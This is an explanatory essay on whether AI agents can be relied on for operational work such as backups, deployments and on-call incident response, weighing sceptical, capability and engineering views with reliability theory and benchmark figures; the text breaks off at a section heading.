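# Can AI agents be relied on to do operational work?

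## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a job in steps, using tools such as a command line, a database client or a cloud provider's console. Companies have begun to give agents the routine technical work of keeping computer systems running, such as releasing new software versions, moving databases, making backups and answering alerts at night. Some of the agents' work looks right and passes its tests, then fails in service weeks later. People disagree about what this implies and whether better models would fix it. Most of the terms in this debate are older than language models, because engineers have had to decide for decades when they can depend on a machine.

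### Operational jobs

An operational job is an ongoing responsibility to keep a technical system working. A deployment, for example, puts a new version of a program into production, the live system that users depend on. Engineers usually start with a few machines, watch the error rate, and return to the old version (a rollback) if it climbs. A database migration changes the layout of stored data or moves the data elsewhere, often while customers are still reading and writing it. A nightly backup copies the data somewhere safe. An on-call shift makes one person or agent responsible for every alert over a day or a week, including finding the cause of each incident and fixing it so that it doesn't recur.

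Most published measurements of agents come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an automatic score. Typically the agent gets a private copy of some system and a written goal. When it stops, a script grades the result and the tester discards the copy. Operational jobs, by contrast, repeat. The backup runs every night, so an error that occurs in one run out of a hundred will happen three or four times a year. An operational job also has no clear end, since a migration that finished on Sunday can still break an accounting program that nobody runs until the end of the quarter. Other people and programs are using and changing the same system while the agent works, and the agent may do damage that nobody can undo.

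A deployment on its own looks much like a benchmark task, but responsibility for what the change does afterwards makes it part of an operational job.

### How an agent acts on a system

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) show in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI's definition stresses independent work on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. In an agent, the model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a request, such as to run a command. The harness checks the request against the limits its builders set, runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends the record back. This loop repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or the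 harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. The model ordinarily carries nothing over from one session to the next, so the harness has to supply anything the agent should know about earlier runs from a file or database. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat reliability as a property of the whole loop, because the loop can fail even when each reply looks plausible. The agent may act on an out-of-date note, skip a check or retry without end.

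### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms. A service is a system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and a failure is the event in which that behaviour departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can stay dormant (many engineers say latent) for years, having no effect until some condition activates it. It then produces an error, which may spread from one component to another and causes a failure if it reaches the users. The failure of one system is a fault for any other system that depends on it.

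The scheme already has a place for agents. In it, every system has administrators, who have the authority to manage, modify and repair the system and who can be "humans or other systems". The scheme also counts maintenance as a form of development, so any repair can introduce a new fault.

### A backup that reports success

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a script that backs up a customer database every night. In the agent's script, one line runs a dump program, which reads out the whole database as text, and pipes the text into a compression program, which writes the file. Another line checks whether that command succeeded and writes "success" or "failed" to a log. The agent runs the script, which produces a good backup file. It finds the file and a "success" in the log, and finishes.

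Six weeks later someone changes the database password. From that night the dump program cannot log in and produces no data. The compression program compresses the empty input and exits normally, and the script logs "success". This happens every night for five months, until a disk fails and an engineer finds that the latest backup is empty. The script keeps only thirty days of files, so it deleted the last good copy months ago.

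The trouble comes from how Bash, the usual command interpreter on Linux, treats commands joined in a pipeline. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, a page of the Bash manual, the exit status of a pipeline is that of its last command unless an option called pipefail is on. The agent left it off. People make the same mistake. dbi services' *linux how to check the exit status of several piped commands*, a post on the consultancy's blog, describes a customer's critical database whose backups had always returned a success status although the files on disk were all empty. In *use bash pipefail option so that failed dumps are reported as such*, the developer intrigeri (2010) corrected the same fault in backupninja, a backup tool.

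In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the missing option was the fault, which lay dormant from the day the agent wrote the script until the new password activated it. The empty files were the error, and the failure occurred only when someone tried to restore the data. The request may also be partly to blame, if the engineer asked for a nightly file and never mentioned getting the data back. Under the same definitions, a service can also fail because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

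The script had passed many checks by then. It ran without crashing, and its first output was sound. A file with the right date appeared every morning. A program that tests compressed files for damage would have found none, because an empty archive is valid. The log read "success", the monitoring page based on the log stayed green, and the weekly summary based on that page showed seven good backups out of seven. These last three, apparently separate safeguards all relied on the same exit status, so they were wrong together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

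An alarm on file size would have caught an empty file, but might not have caught a dump that left out one small table. A trial restore, which loads last night's file into a spare database and compares it with the live one, catches both. It has to be repeated regularly, because it would have passed on the first night. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of its handbook on keeping services running, compares a broken recovery process to a burned-out light bulb, which nobody notices until they flick the switch, and advises testing the full recovery continuously and automatically. Of 19 data recoveries that Google studied, the hardest involved gradual corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released.

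### Reliability, availability and the nines

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Availability is the share of time in which a service works. The two can differ widely, though people often use the words interchangeably. AWS's *Availability*, a page of Amazon's cloud documentation, describes a system that runs for an average of 150 days between failures and needs one hour to recover. That is 3,600 hours up for every hour down, or 99.97% available. If failures occur randomly at a constant rate, the system's chance of running for *t* days without one is e^(−*t*/150), or 82% for a month and about 9% for a year. A web shop can tolerate that, but a month-long data transfer that has to restart after any interruption would fail nearly one time in five.

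Engineers usually count availability in nines. A year has 8,760 hours, so a target of 99.9% (three nines) allows 8.76 hours of downtime and a target of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes. The allowances in the table come from Google's *Availability Table*, and the typical uses come from AWS.

| Availability | Downtime allowed per year | Per month | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.65 days | 7.2 hours | Batch processing, data transfer jobs |
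| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43.2 minutes | Internal tools |
| 99.95% | 4.38 hours | 21.6 minutes | Online commerce |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 4.32 minutes | Video delivery, broadcasting |
| 99.999% | 5.26 minutes | 25.9 seconds | Cash machines, telecommunications |

Dependencies lower these figures. In AWS's example, a service designed for 99.99% availability that cannot work without two others of the same standard has an availability of 99.97%, because the three availabilities multiply. Duplication raises availability, so two components at 99.9%, either of which can carry the load, give 99.9999%. That calculation holds only if the two fail independently, which the log and the monitoring page in the backup example did not.

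An error budget is the amount of failure a target allows, or one minus the target. Google's *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the handbook, describes how it is used. The people responsible for a service agree on a target for the quarter, a monitoring system measures the service's actual performance, and developers may release new versions as long as some budget remains. If failures use it up, releases stop for a while and work shifts to making the system more resilient. The budget can be counted in minutes, requests or, for a batch job, records processed. For example, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% may fail 250 of them.

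Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deployments a year and 99% of them succeed. If each of the ten failures takes the service down for half an hour, the total downtime is five hours, which is well within a 99.9% availability target but nearly six times what a 99.99% target allows. The team could improve the agent until only one deployment in a thousand fails, which would reduce downtime to 30 minutes a year. Or it could leave the agent as it is and build monitoring that detects failures and rolls them back within five minutes, which would reduce downtime to 50 minutes. Either would meet the stricter target if nothing else went wrong that year, but faster rollback doesn't help when a bad change has permanently destroyed data.

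### The job sets the threshold

How reliable an agent must be depends on the service it works on. AWS advises that deployments, rollbacks and data migrations should meet the availability goal of the service they touch, so an agent doing the same work must meet a much higher standard on a network of cash machines than on an internal project tracker. Aiming higher than the job requires is wasteful. Google says each increment in reliability can cost up to 100 times as much as the one before, and calculates that a service with $1 million in revenue gains only $900 by going from 99.9% to 99.99%. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower target than its business software because rapid change was more important for YouTube at that stage. Aviation has a far stricter standard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the American regulator's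 target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Whether a percentage is good enough also depends on what it measures. With 99.99% uptime, users lose less than an hour of service a year. If 99.99% of the bytes in a two-gigabyte file are correct, up to 200 kilobytes are garbage, which Google calls catastrophic in most cases. Similarly, missing the nightly backup three times a year does little harm if someone is told each time.

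### Three views

Sceptics argue that agents will not do operational jobs dependably, because dependability is different from the skill that developers have been improving. The best evidence for this view so far comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from accuracy, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

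On the capability view, most unreliability comes from a lack of skill, and it will shrink as models get better at checking their own work, noticing odd results and keeping track of a long job. If so, a stronger model should think to set pipefail or do the trial restore without being asked.

On the engineering view, dependability comes from the safeguards around the agent (permissions, staged releases, independent checks, rollbacks). An agent that makes mistakes can therefore do dependable work if these are in place, and even a brilliant agent can wreck a system that lacks them. Pan and colleagues recommend that operators spell out an agent's duties as they would for a junior colleague and restrict its powers as they would for an untrusted service account (a login that belongs to a program).

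The three views disagree on several questions of fact. One is whether passing a test shows that the work is done. Another is how quickly an agent's success rate falls as it repeats a job hundreds of times or takes on longer jobs, and whether newer models only start with a higher rate or also decline more slowly. A third is whether agents can find and repair the cause of an incident on a live system or only silence the alert. Records of production failures are relevant to all three views, because a deleted database may be the result of poor judgement by the model or of a permission that nobody should have granted. Human performance is also relevant, because people wrote broken backup scripts long before agents did and may or may not be good at catching an agent's mistakes. The views also disagree on how much trouble-free running should be convincing, given that the backup script logged more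 than six months of it.

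## The case that agents will not do these jobs dependably

Some sceptics use agents every day. Alex Palcuie works on the team that keeps Anthropic's language model Claude running, and he describes that work in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk that InfoQ published in August 2026. He often asks Claude about an incident before he opens his dashboards, his company doesn't limit how much he uses it, and the researchers who train it sit nearby. Asked whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents, he answers "It's a no." He says that if a model could be on call, his team would not be hiring in London, Dublin and the United States.

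Palcuie adds that he would not be surprised if a future model could do it. His objection is to current agents, which he says fail too often and may still have a long way to go. Other sceptics argue that putting a model in charge of a live system will not produce dependable results, however capable the model becomes.

Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, makes two arguments of this kind. One, in *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026; SRE is site reliability engineering, a common name for operational work), is about fixation, where someone settles on one explanation of an incident and keeps pursuing it after it has stopped being useful. Clever people do this often, and he is convinced that an agent working alone will never escape it. Many incidents would not expose the problem, but he calls incident response "a 100% game" because a team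 has to recover from every incident. His remedy is several responders with different perspectives, who could all be agents if something coordinated them.

Hochstein's other argument, in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), applies to teams of agents too. An agent on call is automation that controls another system. It has to be complex to cope with many situations, but that complexity makes the combined system harder for people to understand. He predicts that agents will face an incident they cannot handle and will make it worse with attempted repairs before a person is called in. Engineers would then have to work out both the original fault and what the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. He expects more capable models to be harder to predict.

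Hochstein was answering *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), in which Tane proposes that agents take every alert first and page an engineer only when they cannot work out the problem. Tane sells a product for this. The proposal requires agents to recognise when they cannot handle a problem, and the evidence on that is discouraging. In *New Paper*, a newsletter post on an early version of their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report that on one of two benchmarks, most models did no better than chance at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Those benchmarks cover general assistance and customer service, so agents may do better or worse on incidents.

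### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made the best-known argument that agents are not yet dependable in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compared them to self-driving vehicles. A truck was driving itself on roads in 1986, and in 2014 a Waymo car gave Karpathy a perfect ride around Palo Alto. He thought the technology was close, but eleven years later he still called it unfinished. He attributes the delay to a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes as much work as the one before. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

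If each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes *c* units of work, the failure rate after *w* units is 10^(−*w*/*c*). The same amount of work that cuts failures from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100 later cuts them only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The success rate therefore seems to stall just below 100% even when work continues at the same pace.

Rabanser and colleagues expect agents to follow the same pattern. They think high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unreliability stops being a problem, and they do not think agents based on language models are on track to reach it. If the linear trend in their reliability scores continued, the scores would reach 100% in three years. They don't expect it to continue, because they think each tenfold reduction in failures will be as hard as the last.

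Nobody has measured whether that rule holds for agents, and it doesn't determine how long each nine takes. At Tesla's pace, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would need between five and seven and a half years to reach 99.999%. Agents could improve faster, since they are software. Patel pointed out that language models already have much of the general understanding that self-driving teams had to build, and that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy accepted the point about cost but doubted how much of that understanding models already have. He also thinks production software is like driving because mistakes can be very expensive. Patel observed that an agent writes code constantly, so even if it made as few errors per unit of work as a human driver, who makes one about every seven years, its errors would be much more frequent.

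Karpathy called the problem tractable, and his opinion of agents has since risen. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that things had "changed fundamentally" as of December 2025 and that he could not remember when he last corrected the model. But he was describing vibe coding, in which a programmer accepts a model's code with little review. In the earlier interview, he had largely exempted vibe coding from the march of nines because mistakes in it do little harm.

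### Faults that appear only in service

The later nines take more work to reach partly because the remaining faults are ones that a trial does not trigger. Load is the easiest cause of such faults to calculate. A program usually borrows a database connection from a pool of fixed size, holds it while its query runs and then returns it. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number of connections in use as *L* = *λW*, where *λ* is the number of requests per second and *W* is the number of seconds each one holds a connection. Suppose the pool has 100 connections and a new version of the program contains a slow query.

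| Situation | Requests per second | Seconds held | Connections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, normal query | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Test, slow query | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Live, normal query | 400 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Live, slow query | 400 | 0.5 | 200 |

The slow query passes the test because it occupies only 2.5 of the 100 connections. The test would not exhaust the pool until each request held its connection for 20 seconds, whereas the live service runs out at a quarter of a second. With the slow query, 100 connections can complete only 200 requests a second while 400 arrive. After one minute 12,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait another minute. Users who give up and try again add more requests. An agent might respond by starting more copies of the program, each with its own pool, which would put more work on an already overloaded database. Hochstein's *Quick thoughts on GitHub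 Actions Aug 26 incident* discusses a real case of saturation, in which write traffic overwhelmed the main database behind a service that runs automated jobs for programmers. He notes that databases in this state can be very hard to rescue.

Load also makes requests overlap. By the same formula, the test has an average of 0.25 requests in progress at once, and the live service has 20. If two requests both read that one item is left in stock before either records a sale, the shop sells it twice. This is very unlikely when requests arrive one at a time.

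Real data contain combinations that nobody thought to test. Palcuie recounts that on New Year's Eve, Claude's servers began returning errors from image-processing code that had been live for weeks. The code failed only on requests with exactly 22 images, and no one had sent one until that night, when about 200 accounts did. Claude traced the fault, found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, and concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported an ordinary bug.

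Other faults appear simply because time passes. Security certificates expire. A service that writes two gigabytes of logs a day to a disk with 300 gigabytes free will stop after 150 days. A wrong setting may have no effect until the machine next restarts, long after the agent that changed it has reported success. Avoiding changes doesn't help either, because a system that nobody changes eventually stops working, as Hochstein says in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*. He considers rare changes especially dangerous because the tools for them are less mature and people have had less practice making them.

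Test systems also differ from live ones. A query that reads every row of a table might take a hundredth of a second on a test copy with 10,000 rows and 50 seconds on a live table with 50 million. Settings differ too, including feature flags, which turn on parts of a program without a new release. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes a late-evening message saying that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. They had disappeared that morning when a flag was turned on. Like the backup script's failure, this one was silent, because the missing tests could not report a problem.

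Two services can each work as designed and still fail together. Hochstein writes that the owners of an overloaded database can see that the pattern of queries has changed, but they have to ask the team whose system sends the queries to learn why. An agent that tests its own service against simulated versions of the others would miss this kind of failure.

Changes made by people fail in all these ways too. The case against relying on agents therefore depends on a further claim that experienced people keep such faults from becoming disasters and agents cannot.

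### Systems that are always partly broken

The physician Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* is the usual authority on how people keep complex systems running. It is about patient safety, but a Kitchen Soap blog post on web operations, also titled *How Complex Systems Fail*, recommends it as required reading for anyone running web infrastructure. Cook argues that a complex system always contains many latent faults. Removing them all would cost too much, and people can rarely tell beforehand how a small fault might contribute to an accident. Defences and spare capacity stop most faults from doing harm, so a catastrophe requires several at once. The set of faults keeps changing as people repair and replace parts. The system always runs partly broken, and it keeps working because operators continually adapt it. They move resources to where they expect demand, protect weak parts, prepare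 a way to retreat and look for early signs of trouble. According to Cook, they learn to do this through close contact with failure, which shows them where performance starts to deteriorate.

If Cook is right, the documentation an agent is given doesn't quite match the real system. An engineer may know that the standby database has been out of date since spring and that nobody should switch to it, even though the outage instructions say to. Hochstein similarly says in *Synthesis is harder than analysis* that this expertise depends on the messy details of one organisation's system. A model could know all the public literature on databases and still lack that expertise.

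Cook's essay offers general observations without measurements, and he does not discuss language models. He describes people as the part of a system that adapts, but his reasoning does not show that software could not do this. He also says that safety belongs to a whole system, not to any one person or device, which fits the engineering view at least as well as the sceptical one.

He also warns that new technology that removes frequent small failures can introduce rare large ones. People may make many other changes before a large failure occurs and never connect it to the technology, which makes agents harder to judge. A team whose agents halve the number of incidents could still have the incident Hochstein predicts.

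### Whether records can replace experience

*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes why current agents lack local knowledge. An engineer who has seen a type of fault before recognises its symptoms and checks the likely cause directly. An agent is typically started when an alert fires, investigates, and then loses its working notes, so it approaches each incident as a newly hired engineer would.

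Palcuie gives an example from Claude's servers, which cache intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. When they lose the cache, they must redo that work, and on his graphs requests roughly double as the errors appear. Each time, Claude attributes this to a rise in demand and advises adding servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times, and he thinks a new colleague would believe Claude's explanation.

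The obvious reply is to write the knowledge down and give it to the agent. That requires a harness that stores the notes, not a better model. Engineers already write postmortems, reports on what failed and how they fixed it, and linking a new incident to related old ones makes the new one easier to fix, according to *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*. *Incident Memory* (2026) proposes sorting recorded incidents by type of failure and extracting for each type one sequence of steps that a responder can replay, which doesn't require retraining the model. Tane would connect an agent to logs, measurements, release history, code and a register of who owns each service. Google's *AI in SRE* describes both systems that add live context to alerts and agents meant to take on complex on-call duties.

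Giving agents written knowledge already works in some cases. The record of the flag change let Claude explain the missing tests, and on New Year's Eve it had a file in which Palcuie had described how a request travels through Anthropic's servers. Written knowledge also remains available when an engineer resigns. Cook himself notes that experts leave and that every complex system has trainees among its operators, so relying on people's unwritten knowledge is also risky.

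How well this reply works depends on why the knowledge was unwritten. If nobody had bothered to record that the standby database was out of date, a sentence in a file solves the problem. A note helps less with Palcuie's cache. He says it teaches Claude about that one situation, but that Claude will go on confusing correlation with cause in the other 99 situations. Cook thinks identical accidents hardly ever recur, because the underlying flaws keep changing. If he is right, a library of old repairs would help most with routine incidents and least with the worst ones. However, types of fault do recur with different details, and experienced engineers rely on that.

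People must also be able to tell when the records are wrong. Claude drafts postmortems for Palcuie's team, and he finds them readable but thinks Claude is too quick to name a single cause. His team tells Claude to leave a marked gap for a person to fill wherever it is unsure, because he has seen unchecked reports spread through a company and replace the accurate account of what happened. He also worries that engineers will lose their skill if agents handle all the easier incidents.

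The evidence, mostly testimony from a few engineers, suggests that missing local knowledge is a weaker objection than it first appears, because records can supply much of it. Records don't supply the judgement to see that a familiar-looking graph has an unfamiliar cause. A better model might have that judgement, so this part of the objection amounts to "not yet". Records also don't address Hochstein's worry about agents that people cannot predict, which remains a "not by this method" objection.

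### What would refute the sceptics

In *Life comes at you fast*, Hochstein observes that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had fallen to one nine of availability over 60 days, and that programming with language models does not yet seem to have improved reliability the way it has improved productivity. But public uptime figures are weak evidence about agents, because a service can also go down when its traffic grows, and the figures don't separate that from anything agents did.

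The "not yet" claim would be wrong if agents reached 99.9% to 99.999% reliability on unattended, high-stakes work. An earlier sign would be each additional nine arriving faster than the one before, for a similar level of effort. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes agents' reliability scores, but they come from the same kind of benchmark tasks as the study by Rabanser and colleagues, so improvement there would be only indirect evidence about operational work.

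Tane suggests a trial that any team could run. For two weeks, an agent investigates the team's noisiest alert before any engineer looks at it, and the team counts how often the engineers reach a conclusion that the agent did not. A good result would show that agents can take over tedious work, but it would be little evidence of how they handle the incidents sceptics fear, because an alert that everyone dismisses without reading is usually a false alarm.

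An agent would refute "not by this method" if it could take responsibility for a live service that its team kept changing, with full records but nobody quietly correcting its mistakes. When it met faults that the records did not describe, it would have to repair them or call a person before making them worse. The strongest test would replace the model with a better one and leave the records and safeguards unchanged. If harmful repairs then fell to the level of experienced engineers, greater capability alone would have made the agent dependable, which these sceptics say it cannot do. Hochstein's prediction would be wrong if many teams let agents make repairs and the incident he describes still did not occur over years of use.

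## The case that dependability is coming with capability

People who expect better models to fix the problem accept most of what the sceptics report, but they attribute the failures to gaps in skill, which each generation of models has narrowed. In their view, an agent that succeeds nine times in ten fails the tenth time because that case requires a skill the agent lacks.

Some failures that look like unreliability have become less common as models improved. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. In 12 of 31 failed runs, a GPT-4 model from 2023 kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for the GPT-4 model, although o1's failures came on harder tasks.

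A GPT-5 result in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also suggests that most failures come from missing skill. METR, Kwa's organisation, is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded in half its attempts at the mixed tasks, about two-thirds of its failures were on tasks it always failed. The other third were the erratic kind that worries sceptics most.

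### How METR measures progress

Kwa and colleagues wanted a scale that would work for both weak and strong models, so they used human working time. They assembled 170 software tasks, from one-second choices to 30-hour projects, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

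The curve has a simple form. If *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *t* is the time the task takes a person, then

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*β*

where *β* sets how steeply success falls with length. Take *β* = 1 and a horizon of four hours. The odds on a one-hour task are 4 to 1, which is an 80% success rate, and the odds on an eight-hour task are 1 to 2, or 33%. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter, so the real *β* was a little below 1.

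With *β* = 1, every doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success on a task of any fixed length. An agent that fails a one-hour task one time in five would fail it one time in nine after one doubling and one time in 17 after two. Cutting the odds of failure tenfold, which adds about one nine of reliability, takes 3.3 doublings. Each nine would still take as long as the last, as in Karpathy's march of nines, but at one doubling every four months each would take only about 13 months.

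Nobody has checked the curve at the high-reliability end. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% trend to resemble the 50% and 80% trends, which have been very similar. Converting a horizon at one success rate into a horizon at another requires further assumptions about how failures build up over a long job.

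A horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, a year of nightly backups is a short task done 365 times, so a horizon of many hours is little evidence that the agent will get the two-hundredth backup right.

### The latest figures

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days, and that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR reported a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its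 current tasks. Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at about four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

The best models are hard to measure because there are too few tasks that they fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which makes it hard to tell whether progress accelerated or the data are just noisy.

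Two reanalyses support the trend more than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) doesn't dispute the exponential growth, but it found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold gains.

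In November 2026, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported on its newer evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Operational work includes some things a script can check, such as whether a service is answering requests, and others that somebody has to judge, such as whether a strange graph deserves attention.

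### Finding the cause of an incident

Early results on operational tasks were poor. ITBench, a 2025 benchmark by Jha and colleagues, contains 94 scenarios in reliability engineering, security compliance and cost management. The first agents tested on it succeeded at 13.8% of the reliability tasks and 25.2% of the compliance tasks, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of the field.

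By October 2026, models were doing far better at one part of the job, finding the root cause of a failure. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this in a system made of many small services. It used 90 cases from eight public datasets, including five from ITBench. Each case gave the agent the period of the incident, a list of candidate components, and records such as measurements, logs and traces of calls between services. The agent had to name the faulty component, and a random guess was right about 5% of the time.

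The study compared three simple harnesses with five published agents whose designers had fixed parts of the investigation in advance. One harness gave the model a package of evidence in a single call. Another let it query the records in SQL, a database language. The third was Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which wrote its own analysis programs. Averaged over three mid-priced models, the simple harnesses ranked the right component first in 65% to 77% of cases. The published agents did so in 16% to 53% of cases, and statistical methods without a language model in 6% to 39%.

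One case shows how a fixed procedure can go wrong. In an online shop, a fault had left the inventory service with no running program behind it, so it refused every request from the shopping cart. All the visible errors came from the cart, because nothing reached the inventory service. The SQL agent found 1,291 log lines in which the cart failed to connect to inventory, checked that inventory's traffic had dropped to zero, and identified inventory as the cause. A published agent called FoA chose a generic procedure that had no step for reading logs, and blamed the cart.

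Stronger models were also more accurate, up to a point. The table lists the models by their score on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Ability index | Single call | SQL agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.9 | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5 | 60.0% | 71.1% | not run |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.1 | 75.6% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
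| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46.3 | 57.8% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.8 | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.4 | 82.2% | not run | 86.7% |

The best evidence for the capability view comes from repeated runs. Bi and colleagues ran the SQL agent and Codex three times on every case with each of two models, Luna and the stronger Sol. The result changed from run to run in 32% to 36% of cases with Luna, but in only 7% or 8% with Sol. Switching to Sol raised the share of cases that an agent solved at least once by just 2 to 7 points. By subtraction, the agents solved about half the cases every time with Luna and about four-fifths with Sol. Most of Sol's benefit was therefore consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues had found improving only slowly in other kinds of work. Giving the same model more time to reason helped much less, adding 2 to 4 points.

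Three runs with two models are a small basis for a general rule, and the cases were tidier than many real incidents. Bi and colleagues excluded cases with several faults at once, but according to Cook, such combinations are how catastrophes happen. The agents only named a component and didn't repair anything, so their scores aren't directly comparable with ITBench's early ones. The results in the Codex column also stop rising at about 87%, although Astra scores well above Flash on the general index. That ceiling counts against the capability view if an experienced engineer could solve the remaining cases, but it is little evidence about models if some of those cases don't contain enough information for anyone to solve them. Benchmarks in which agents must also repair a live system are a harder test.

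### What self-driving cars suggest

Karpathy's comparison to self-driving cars can also support the optimistic case, because those cars did arrive. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, six years after Karpathy's flawless ride. It now carries passengers in several American cities and, by its own count, has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

Driving, like operational work, is an ongoing task in conditions that other people keep changing. But one company's cars do nearly the same thing for millions of miles, so the company can count crashes and learn from each one. Database migrations at a bank and a games company have less in common, and neither firm is likely to publish its near misses. A car in trouble can also usually slow down and stop, while an agent halfway through a migration may have no safe place to stop. Unlike a car, though, the agent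 can often rehearse on a copy of the database first.

The comparison doesn't show that capability alone was enough, either. Waymo limited its service to areas it had mapped, added cities gradually, and had staff advise cars that got stuck. These safeguards around the driver support the engineering view at least as well.

### Human help on long tasks

OpenAI's reports on its own research staff contain some of the most detailed figures on agents in real work, and both sceptics and optimists can cite them. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026), a Polish news report from Spider's Web, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months had needed at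 least one human intervention. Engineers can't leave an agent on call overnight if they have to step in that often.

Optimists reply that agents need less help than they used to. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents finish a task on their own.

| Length of task in human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

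The odds of success, the natural measure on METR's curve, rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. With *β* = 1, a horizon that doubled every four months would have raised the odds by a factor of about 3.4 over the same seven months. Agents' performance on real work at OpenAI therefore seems to have improved at about the benchmark's pace, from a much lower starting point. Some of the rise may not come from better models, because OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

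Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, which is close to an on-call duty, but at only 35% of those that involved launching a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users. Even at the highest of these rates, a person would have to step in on about one task in five. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction, which nobody provides if the agent is working alone.

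### The gap between sometimes and usually

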